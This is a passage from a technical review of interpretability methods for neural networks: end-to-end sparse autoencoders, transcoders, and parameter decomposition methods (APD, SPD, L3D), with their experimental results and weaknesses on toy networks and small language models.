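For the same increase in loss, the local SAEs needed about twice as many active latents or more. At layer 6, with equal numbers of active latents, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local ones. Giving the local SAEs larger dictionaries or twice the data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. A smaller model trained on children's stories gave similar results. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

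SAEs trained on the model's predictions unsurprisingly do better on a test of those predictions. Braun and colleagues replied to this objection that an explanation of a network ought to account for its performance, so training for performance is legitimate. They also checked whether the latents had become harder to interpret, by having one language model describe each latent and another predict the latent's activity from the description. When the SAEs trained with later layers had about as many active latents as local SAEs, they scored about the same. When the two kinds increased the loss by similar amounts, the SAEs trained with later layers scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

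The effect on feature splitting was less uniform, as training on the output reduced some splits and seems to have added others. The local dictionary at layer 6 had separate latents for "led by", "posted by", "killed by" and many similar phrases, while the dictionary trained with later layers had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. But in a region of latents that mostly respond to the marker between documents, the local dictionary had 2 latents and the other had 48.

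Later work suggests that much of the improvement doesn't require a new dictionary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs with squared error and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the loss increase by 20 to 50%. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data at all but the sparsest of four sparsity levels. A rank-two adjustment to a finished SAE gave more than half of the benefit, and combining several such corrections added little. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on squared error share a common error that is easy to correct. If so, the gap in the table is weaker evidence than it first appears that the local SAEs had missed features. The brief KL training improved some scores and lowered others on benchmarks of how cleanly latents isolate concepts.

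Evidence from transcoders also suggests that some of what dictionaries copy has little effect on predictions. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers usually apply them to the MLP layers, a language model's blocks of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in such layers and passed the result through a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, but a substantially higher reconstruction error. The linear map's training loss included KL divergence, which helps it in this comparison, but the result still shows that a less accurate copy can preserve the model's predictions better.

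### The right output by another route

A frozen network can turn many different activation vectors into the same prediction. An end-to-end SAE may therefore learn a direction that has the right effect through a later transformation that the network doesn't normally use, or uses for something else. The latents would then explain how the network gets its answer with the SAE inserted, not how the original network does.

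Braun and colleagues saw signs of this. At layer 6, the SAEs trained only on KL divergence had a loss similar to the local SAEs', but produced activations much further from the originals at every later layer. Runs with different random seeds also found quite different latents. Part of the mismatch came from a change of scale. After the first position, the reconstructed vectors had on average 31% of their original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, which compensates for much of this shrinkage. But later layers add their results to the residual stream, and those additions are too large relative to the shortened vector. Correcting for length made the reconstructions much better, but the differences between the three kinds of SAE remained.

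The later-layer term was meant to keep the network from computing its output in a different way, and it largely restored the later activations. The error in those layers was very close to the local SAE's, but about nine more latents were active per token than with KL alone. This makes a different computation less likely, although similar activations don't prove that the computation was the same.

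Two small models with known mechanisms show why, though both involve transcoders. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Most training points were random, but 5% were the same point, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. To match the layer's mechanism, the transcoder would need three active latents for that point, one for each non-zero input. It instead learned a single latent that activates on the point and outputs the memorised answer, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The original layer computes this point the same way as any other.

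Memorisation depended on how often the point appeared multiplied by how heavily the loss penalised activity. Olah removed the memorised latent by also comparing Jacobians, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorised latent makes three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah presents this as a preliminary idea and doubts that matching the Jacobians perfectly is desirable in real networks, where superposition adds small irrelevant entries to the Jacobian.

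*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two statements is true. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Trained on all 16 possible inputs, the transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. Instead, eight first-layer latents served as a lookup table for the final answer. Training favored this solution because it penalizes activating a new latent but adds almost no penalty when an already active one writes to another layer. But in the original model, the answer depends on the second layer, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the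 computation.

So a replacement can match the activations at every layer and still skip a step. Braun and colleagues' SAEs are less likely to fail this way, because the network's own layers compute everything after the SAE. The risk is greater when a dictionary replaces the layers themselves.

### Changing what each layer receives

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for such compensation in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained on the KL divergence of the final output. Each transcoder can receive either the activations that the original model would have produced (the clean-input protocol) or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders (the error-propagating protocol). If each transcoder had learned what its MLP layer does, switching between the two protocols should make little difference.

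Training on the model's output made a large difference. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy loss for transcoders that each replace one layer, and for VPD, which runs the network with only the pieces of its own weights needed for a given input.

| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
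| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to work around one another's errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together.

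VPD was the most stable method, but not the most accurate under every protocol. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues see this difference as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a method that can compensate for a known pattern of errors should do better on that pattern. VPD had shown a broader advantage in sparsity and accuracy over transcoders trained to copy activations, but this advantage disappeared once both methods were trained on the output.

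The experiment is good evidence against these transcoders and weaker evidence for VPD. During training, VPD removes random sets of weight pieces from random parts of the network, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge includes situations much like both protocols. Its stability may therefore come partly from training under varied conditions. The comparison doesn't include transcoders trained on a mixture of the two protocols, which would help separate this explanation from others. Its end-to-end transcoders also lacked the later-layer term that Braun and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for this kind of problem.

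### Preserving predictions other than the model's own

The model's next-token probabilities aren't the only output a dictionary could preserve. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs protect the predictions that an outside observer could make from the activations, for example about whether a sentence is in the past tense. Suppose the table X has one row of activations for each of n tokens. The matrix

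K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

converts any list of n target values into the predictions of the best ridge regression, a linear prediction with a penalty λ on large weights. The reconstructed activations give a second matrix, K̂. Training adds the squared difference between K and K̂ to the usual reconstruction error.

By default, this difference gives equal weight to all possible targets, but the analyst can give some more weight than others. In an artificial dataset with a group of weak features, giving extra weight to targets based on that group reduced the distortion in predictions of those targets by 25.3%, without visibly worsening reconstruction. The data and sparsity were the same as for the ordinary SAE, so the improvement came from the weighting.

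This goal differs from end-to-end training because the regressions are fitted afresh to the reconstruction. Rotating all the activations leaves K unchanged, but the network's fixed weights would no longer process them correctly, so Deshpande keeps the squared error in the loss. When inserted into GPT-2 small, the decoder-preserving SAEs gave a KL divergence 1 to 2.6% lower than ordinary ones on web text. But their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. A better average match to the model's output can hide a worse match on a particular task, which is also a problem for end-to-end SAEs.

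### Settings in the output loss

End-to-end training uses the network's output to help determine which variation matters, but the analyst chooses how to measure changes in that output. KL divergence, for example, isn't symmetric. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an SAE changes these to 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.144 when weighted by the original probabilities and 0.071 when weighted by the new ones. The first version penalizes the SAE more for suppressing unlikely tokens. A loss that depended only on which token is most likely would register no change.

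The loss terms for later layers need weights too. Braun and colleagues set the total weight, β, to 2.5 for SAEs at layers 2 and 6 but to 0.05 at layer 10, and divided it equally among the layers being matched. They didn't try other divisions and expected that better ones exist. Karvonen found that squared error and KL divergence could differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations had been normalised. The short correction therefore rescales the KL term on every batch to equal the squared error. This saves the analyst from tuning a coefficient, but the equal balance is still a choice that isn't derived from the network.

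All these losses are averages over a collection of text, so changing the mix of texts can change which latents the dictionary learns. A latent that is active on few tokens lowers the average error only slightly, and although it also adds little to the sparsity penalty, it takes up one of a limited number of places in the dictionary. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the features SAEs find depend heavily on the training dataset, and they doubt that end-to-end training in its basic form solves all the problems they describe. If the network uses a direction only on inputs that the collection lacks, such as a programming language missing from the web text, leaving that direction out of the dictionary does not raise the output loss.

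## Splitting the weights: attribution-based parameter decomposition

A dictionary trained on the model's output still describes activations, and the network may turn altered activations into the right answer through computations it doesn't normally use. Splitting the weights reduces this risk because the parts must add up to the network's actual weights. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for finding such parts, and tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew.

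### Three demands on a component

APD puts all of a network's weights into one vector, θ, and splits it into a sum of parameter components, each as long as θ. A component can cover parts of several matrices, and a single weight of 0.5 can be the sum of 0.8 in one component and −0.3 in another. This suits mechanisms that spread over many neurons or layers, but storing full-length components takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so 10,000 components would need about 1.24 trillion numbers.

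Braun and colleagues make three demands:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to θ.
- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component involves few matrices and has a low rank in each. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it.)

Faithfulness alone can't rule out components unrelated to the network, though that is its purpose. Suppose someone trains a separate small network for each task the original can perform. Any input then needs only one of these networks, but none of them has to resemble the original's mechanisms. Adding a last component, equal to θ minus all the others, makes the components sum exactly to θ.

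The leftover component fails the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because removing it from the full network ruins the output. Nobody can check every combination, so APD estimates how much each component matters.

### One training step

For each batch of inputs, APD does the following:

1. It runs the original network and computes the gradient of every output with respect to every weight, that is, how fast the output changes as the weight changes.
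2. It combines these gradients with each component P to get the component's attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change if P were gone.
3. It keeps the k components with the largest attributions and adds them up.
4. It runs the network again with this sum as its weights, compares the output with the original, and adjusts the components to bring the two closer.

The attribution of component P on input x is

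A(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇fₒ(x) · P)² )

where ∇fₒ(x) is the gradient of output o. The dot product is a straight-line estimate of the effect of removing P, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and one component supplies the whole score difference of 10 between them. The first position then receives 99.995% of the attention. The gradient there is almost flat, so the estimated effect of removing the component is a change of about 0.0005. The true change is 0.5, since the head would then attend to both positions equally. Braun and colleagues knew of this weakness, and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) later replaced attributions with trained predictions of what can be removed.

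The number k is an average over the batch, so some inputs can use more components than others and k can be a fraction. Three losses train the components:

- Faithfulness loss: ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …)‖²
- Minimality loss: the difference between the original output and the output with only the chosen components, measured by squared error or KL divergence
- Simplicity loss: the sum of λᵖ over all singular values λ of the chosen components' matrices

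total = faithfulness loss + β × minimality loss + α × simplicity loss

The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of its perpendicular rank-one pieces, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, so APD penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p, which is 0.9 or 1 in the experiments. When p is 0.9, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single value of 1.41 gives about 1.37 for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm. But the penalty also falls when a component gets smaller without changing rank.

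Matching the output may not be enough to recover the original computation, so for some networks Braun and colleagues also trained the chosen components to reproduce the hidden neurons' activations. They didn't want to match activations everywhere, because theories of superposition predict that unused mechanisms add noise before each ReLU, which then removes it. They left open how much to match.

### Why five components fit better than two

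The simplest test case is the toy model of superposition, the network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then has to return them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input has its own column of W, and training often arranges the five columns like the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1, the first input is 1, and the others are 0. Then WᵀWx is about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU sets every entry except the first to zero.

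If we set every column of W except the first to zero, WᵀWx becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the output after the bias and ReLU is unchanged. The other four columns are therefore unnecessary for this input. Keeping each column in turn and setting the rest to zero gives five rank-one matrices that sum to W. Braun and colleagues took these matrices to be the network's mechanisms.

In the experiment, each input was on 5% of the time, independently of the others, so the five-column split needs 0.25 components per example on average. The two-piece split usually needs both pieces whenever any input is on, which happens in 22.6% of examples, so it needs up to 0.45 on average.

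### From description length to the loss

Braun and colleagues derive their demands from the minimum description length principle. Suppose first that all C components have rank one. As with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a sender names the components active on an input and transmits their values, here the attributions at α bits each:

number of active components × (log₂ C + α)

With 100 components, one of them active, and 8 bits per value, this takes about 15 bits, compared with 800 for sending every attribution.

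Rank enters because two rank-one pieces that are always active together can share a name. As separate components they cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, and as one component of rank two they cost log₂ C + 2α. The general formula is

bits per input = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

The first term promotes minimality and the second simplicity. The hyperparameter α sets the balance between them, which Braun and colleagues describe as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, the original network. As α approaches infinity, every component becomes rank one.

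Between these extremes, α determines how often two pieces must be active together for merging them to save bits. If both pieces are active equally often, merging saves bits when the share of one piece's uses that coincide with the other's is above 2α/(log₂ C + 2α). With C = 128 components, that threshold is 22% when α is 1 bit per value and 70% when α is 8 bits.

In the superposition example, the preferred decomposition depends on α. The five columns take 0.25 × (log₂ 5 + α) bits per example. Keeping W whole, as one component of rank two that needs no name, takes 0.226 × 2α bits. The columns give the shorter description only if α is more than about 2.9 bits. Below that, the same principle favours keeping W whole. Nothing in the network determines how precisely to send an attribution.

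The derivation also leaves out the bits needed to describe the components themselves. Its message lists which components were active and how strongly, but not the weights inside them, much as the 2024 work on SAEs left out the dictionary.

The training loss corresponds less closely to a number of bits than the derivation suggests. The formula calls for minimising the number of active components, but in training the analyst fixes it at k, and β multiplies the output error instead. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the attributions directly, without k, but this worked less well for reasons they didn't understand.

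### Results on the toy networks

APD recovered the directions of the five-input network's columns almost exactly. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the columns and their best-matching components was 0.998, and 0.996 for a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions. But the matching components had only 89% and 94% of the correct length. Since the components still summed to W, the missing length must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect the matching components are too short because the simplicity penalty conflicts with the need to reproduce the network's noisy output.

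The second experiment used a network trained to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, a task called compressed computation. A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The layer of neurons adds its result to the stream, and the transpose of the random matrix reads out the answer. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that would never become active, and learned one for each input. Each component used largely the same neurons for its input as the original network did.

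To test whether the components were separable, the team removed half of them at random. The output changed only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Removing supposedly irrelevant components sometimes also did noticeable damage, because those components held part of the computation for a second input.

The third network performed the same task with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD again found components for single inputs, now spanning both layers, but more components than before combined two inputs. Of the three experiments, only this one tests whether a component can span layers, which is a main attraction of the method.

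A fourth network, which the researchers built by hand, approximated four wave-like functions using 10 separate neurons for each. Although no two functions shared a neuron, which should have made the network easy to decompose, small changes in the method's settings produced very different results. The researchers picked the published decomposition from many runs, and some of its weights are missing or in the wrong component.

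### Choosing k with the answer in hand

| Network | Inputs or functions on, on average | k | Weights of the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 inputs | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1, 1, 0.7 |
| Superposition, 40 inputs | 2 | 1 | 1, 10, 20 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 1, 10 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Hand-built functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 0.1, 5, 5 |

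Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning to reach the expected answer. The weights on the loss terms significantly affected the result, as did k to a lesser extent. Learning rates, batch sizes and p mattered less. For the five-input network, they also had to change the method, computing attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that their earlier method recovers the right mechanisms only "for a very narrow range of hyperparameters".

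In the compressed-computation network, APD goes wrong on both sides of that range. With k at 1.28, most batches have more active components than active inputs, and APD spreads some inputs' computations over several components. With k at 1, it spreads out fewer computations, but more components hold two complete computations. Forcing every component to have rank one within each layer nearly solved both problems in the two-layer network. But this constraint prevents APD from finding larger mechanisms, and finding them is one reason to split the weights into full components.

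Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, explained in an interview with Filan (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that the team knew the right answer for their toy networks, so they could search for the value of k that produced it. This shows that some setting of APD gives the expected parts, but not that APD would lead someone to those parts in a network they didn't already understand. For that reason, Sharkey wanted later methods to do without k.

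### How firm the ground truth was

The expected answers were hypotheses. The argument for the columns in the superposition network is strong, because anyone can check that the other columns aren't needed. The argument for the expected answer in compressed computation was much weaker. There, APD split both the matrix leading into the neurons and the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, one for each input, and Braun and colleagues reported that it had identified the true mechanisms.

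Five months later, Bushnaq and colleagues, who included two of the same lead researchers, applied SPD to the same kind of network. SPD decomposed the input matrix as APD had, but treated the output matrix as a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers wrote that they had originally been unsure which answer was right, but now concluded that APD's was wrong and attributed the error to a poorly chosen k. SPD reproduced the neurons' contributions more accurately, which supports their conclusion. But SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one part per input when they set the penalty for using parts too high, although the network's output then became much less accurate.

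This case also weakens an argument for working with weights. Braun and colleagues had argued that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting because components must sum to fixed weights, so extra ones should bring no benefit, whereas a transcoder can always add narrower latents. But the 100 parts of the output matrix did sum to the right weights. If SPD's answer is correct, faithfulness did not prevent the split, and the choice of k encouraged it.

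In the interview, Sharkey was undecided about whether a network has a ground-truth decomposition. He suggested that even for a hand-designed network, the designer's account might be better than the alternatives only because it is shorter and simpler. Filan asked whether APD would merge a car's steering wheel and speedometer into one part, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and he agreed that separating mechanisms requires inputs that use one without the other. The parts that APD finds therefore depend on the data as well as on k and α.

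### The dispute over compressed computation

Another problem with the second experiment was the network itself. It seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which would make it an example of computation in superposition, where a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Braun and colleagues had given the phenomenon a different name because they suspected that it might not depend on sparse inputs in the expected way.

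Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that the network did something else. They first posted the analysis in 2025, and Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's lead authors, supervised it. Their starting point is the random matrix E that maps the inputs into the residual stream. Its 100 directions are only nearly perpendicular, so reading the inputs straight back out gives EᵀEx instead of x. If M = I − EᵀE is the difference, the neurons have to supply

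ReLU(x) + Mx

and not just ReLU(x). The matrix M mixes a little of every input into every other output.

The obvious way to use 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is on, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline, which was the main sign that it was sharing neurons effectively among the functions. But when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. The advantage grew as they increased the entries of M, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about that size, and Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline there.

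To check whether M was useful only for helping training find a good solution, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss immediately went back to the baseline or above. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write along the 50 directions in which M has positive eigenvalues. Their title includes "probably" because they could not fully explain the solution and because a network they constructed from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained one.

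This removes the main reason to think that 100 ReLU computations in superposition were the right answer. APD's components may still describe the weights accurately, since each neuron does contribute to many inputs and the components reproduced those contributions fairly well. But the input matrix would favour a split by input whatever the neurons compute, because an example with one active input needs only the piece that reads that input, as in the superposition network. Finding 100 components is therefore weak evidence that APD can separate computations that share neurons, and the same is true of SPD's result on this network.

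A comment under the 2025 forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* suggested that squared error was part of the problem, because it penalizes a few large errors too little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) followed this up in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. It learned all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than the baseline's. With squared error, the same network learned half the functions and ignored the others.

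They could also explain most of the new solution. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output matrix approximately reverses the input matrix. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. Given the sets, they could use three numbers to build a network with only 1.13 times the trained network's loss.

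This gives parameter decomposition a much better test, since the neurons really are shared and researchers understand how they are shared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run APD and SPD on it but have not yet reported results. The correct decomposition is still only partly known, because they can't fully explain the individual weights.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

APD asks what happens when a component is gone. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, ask instead which small changes to the weights would move the output. Their method, L3D, takes an input and a reference output, which is the network's output on another randomly chosen input. It computes the gradient g of the difference between the two outputs with respect to all the weights. It then learns a set of directions in weight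 space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them reproduce g for any pair:

g ≈ V_out Λ V_in g

V_in measures how strongly g involves each subnetwork, Λ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and V_out converts those values back into a change in the weights. L3D still restricts the rank of each subnetwork, but the subnetworks don't have to sum to the network's weights.

L3D and APD differ in how they treat a network that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₂ equal to zero. Changing w₂ would alter the output whenever x₂ is on, so L3D can assign a subnetwork to it. In APD, the components' entries for w₂ must sum to zero, because the network has nothing there to remove. L3D describes how the network could change, which may be useful for editing it, but a subnetwork need not correspond to anything the network currently does. The subnetwork's sign is also arbitrary, since a direction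 and its opposite work equally well.

On the toy model of superposition, L3D found five subnetworks almost parallel to the columns of W, though it failed to reproduce 19% of the gradient. It had an error of 6.4% on a network whose outputs are weighted sums of 10 inputs. In a third network, groups of five inputs were always on together, so Chrisman and colleagues expected subnetworks of rank five. Subnetworks of rank one reproduced the gradients almost as well, so it was hard to tell from this result how large the mechanisms were. For a deeper network that squares its five inputs, the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to allowing 10% of the subnetworks to be active, as they had in every experiment. With five subnetworks, that allowed half a subnetwork per input on average.

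Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on two real models, whereas APD was never tested on any. They split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. One subnetwork mattered most after "Once upon", and another where "you" should follow "Thank". The reconstruction error was 40%. One block of an image classifier had a lower error, 23%, but 40% of its subnetworks were never active and many of the others were harder to interpret. The researchers describe their choice of blocks, ranks and numbers of subnetworks as relatively arbitrary.

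## Testing which parts are used: random and worst-case ablation

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and the analyst must specify how many components a typical input needs. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), replaces both by testing removals directly. It weakens parts of the weights by random amounts, runs the network again, and trains a predictor of which parts can be removed harmlessly. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds a search for the most damaging removals, and was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

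### Causal importance and masks

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces uvᵀ, called subcomponents. On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g from 0 to 1, which determines how far one can ablate it. At g = 0, removing it wholly or partly should leave the output unchanged. At g = 1, it must stay at full strength. At g = 0.95, weakening it by up to 5% should not change the output.

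To check these values, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. With r = 0 the mask equals g, so the subcomponent is as weak as its importance permits. With r = 1 it keeps its full strength. If g is 0.3, the mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1, and if g is 1, the mask is always 1. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if the network gives nearly the same output for every possible choice of the r's, in all matrices at once. The permitted masks form a box with one dimension for each subcomponent. The weights are the original ones at the corner where every r is 1, and only the important subcomponents remain at the opposite corner, where every r is 0.

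This rule doesn't always determine the importances. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output on some input, perhaps because a later layer makes up for the missing one. Removing both changes the output, so one of them needs an importance of 1 and the other can have 0, but either assignment satisfies the rule.

### How SPD trains

There are too many masks to try them all, so SPD learns to predict the importances. In the toy experiments of Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, each subcomponent has its own small network, usually with 16 hidden neurons. This network takes a single number as input, the dot product of the current activations with the direction v that the subcomponent reads, and outputs the predicted importance g.

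For each batch, SPD runs the original network and records the activations that enter each matrix. The tiny networks turn these into importances. SPD then draws a new r for every subcomponent, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, builds the masked matrices and runs the network with them. Four losses train the subcomponents and the tiny networks together:

- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
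- Reconstruction: the difference between the original output and the output with all matrices masked.
- Layerwise reconstruction: the same difference with only one matrix masked at a time, which is less noisy.
- Importance: the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, multiplied by a small coefficient.

If every subcomponent had an importance of 1, nothing would be ablated and the first three losses would be satisfied. The importance loss prevents this by lowering the values until the masks start to weaken something the output depends on. The reconstruction error then rises, and training either raises the importance again or turns the subcomponent towards a direction that the current input doesn't need. Over many steps, these turns separate the mechanisms.

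Instead of choosing k, the number of active components, the analyst now sets the coefficient on the importance loss. A larger coefficient penalizes each active subcomponent more. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the results were much less sensitive to this coefficient than to k. If unused mechanisms had no effect on the output, any coefficient above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. In practice, their coefficients ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003 across the toy networks, a factor of 600. For networks whose mechanisms are not yet understood, they suggest planting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and choosing settings under which SPD recovers it.

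APD tended to make components too short because it penalised the size of their weights. SPD also avoids this problem by penalising only how often each component is needed. Splitting a subcomponent into two half-strength copies would double SPD's penalty, because both copies would have to stay on. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, by contrast, replacing a latent of value 1 with two latents of value ½ would halve the penalty.

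### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the networks from the APD experiments, except the hand-built one, and on harder versions. For the superposition networks, the table gives the cosine similarity between the expected columns and the best-matching parts, followed by the ratio of their lengths.

| Network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 inputs | 1.000, 0.993 | 0.998, 0.89 |
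| Superposition, 40 inputs | 1.000, 1.010 | 0.996, 0.94 |
| 5 inputs, with identity matrix | 1.000, 0.992 | failed |
| 40 inputs, with identity matrix | 1.000, 1.031 | failed |
| Compressed computation, two layers | one part per input, across both layers | more parts that combine two inputs |
| Compressed computation, three layers | one part per input, across all layers | struggled |

In the five-input network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five became the columns of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The identity matrix makes the task harder because its two pieces are needed on almost every input, while each column is needed only when its own input is on. SPD found both the columns and the identity matrix's pieces without a preset number of either.

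The three-layer network computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. SPD found a subcomponent for each function in each of the three matrices that lead into the neurons, and treated the three output matrices together as one mechanism of rank 51. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly but consistently too large, and the researchers didn't understand why. The results for the deeper networks depended on the random seed. These networks also perform the compressed-computation task, so Bhagat and colleagues' doubts about what the right answer is apply to them too.

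When the penalty on importances was too high, SPD wrongly split the output matrix of the one-layer network into about one part per input. The original code let importances fall slightly below zero, so a mask could run a subcomponent weakly in reverse. When Bushnaq and colleagues prevented this in their work on VPD, the false splitting largely disappeared, so some of the apparent dependence on the penalty had come from this detail of the code.

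### Two false decompositions

It is not enough to check the output with all the unimportant parts removed at once (every r set to 0), though this would be simpler. Two false decompositions show why.

The first comes from the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. Every training input x gets its own component θₓ, which produces the right output on x when it serves as the network's only weights. This component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other inputs. A leftover component, with an importance of 0 on every input, brings the total to the network's weights θ, as it did for the separate networks for each task that APD's faithfulness loss could not rule out. Each input then needs exactly one component, and the output is perfect, but the decomposition is only a lookup table of the training data.

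The lookup table passes when every r is 1, because the weights are then θ, and when every r is 0, because they are then θₓ. It fails when the values are mixed. Even if every θₓ were a copy of θ, with a thousand inputs the leftover would be −999θ, so removing only the leftover would make the weights a thousand times too large.

The second false decomposition replaces a two-dimensional map with pieces for many directions around a circle. For example, the correct decomposition of a two-by-two identity matrix has two pieces, and if the input can point in any direction, nearly every input needs both. The false decomposition could instead use eight directions d₁ to d₈, spaced 22.5 degrees apart over half a turn, each with its own piece ddᵀ. If the importance predictor switches on only the piece closest to the input's direction, that piece alone reproduces the input with an error of at most 20%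 of the input's length. Using more directions reduces the error further. The eight pieces sum to four times the identity, so adding a leftover of −3 times the identity brings the total back to the identity.

The circle needs one active piece instead of two, so the importance loss favours it. But the importance predictor is sorting inputs by direction, which the original matrix doesn't do, and the pieces only store the corresponding outputs. This is the weight-space counterpart of a sparse autoencoder splitting a broad feature into narrow ones.

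Random masks reveal errors in the circle decomposition. For an input x along d₁, removing any combination of the other seven pieces and the leftover should leave the output unchanged. When their r's are random, the output is still x on average, but the typical error is as large as x. Removing only the leftover gives 4x, and removing only the other seven pieces gives −2x. The honest pair has no such errors because both pieces have an importance of 1 and there is no leftover to remove.

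Under the strict rule, researchers could also merge explanations of single inputs into an account of, say, all bracket closing. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second. If the rule holds, a network with both sets still gives roughly the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, however, merging θₓ with the component for another input could ruin both outputs.

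This danger arises in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a decomposition trained on the outputs at r = 0 easily reproduces them almost perfectly. They leave this term out of VPD because a good score on it wouldn't mean that the decomposition had captured more of the computation.

### SPD on two sentences in GPT-2

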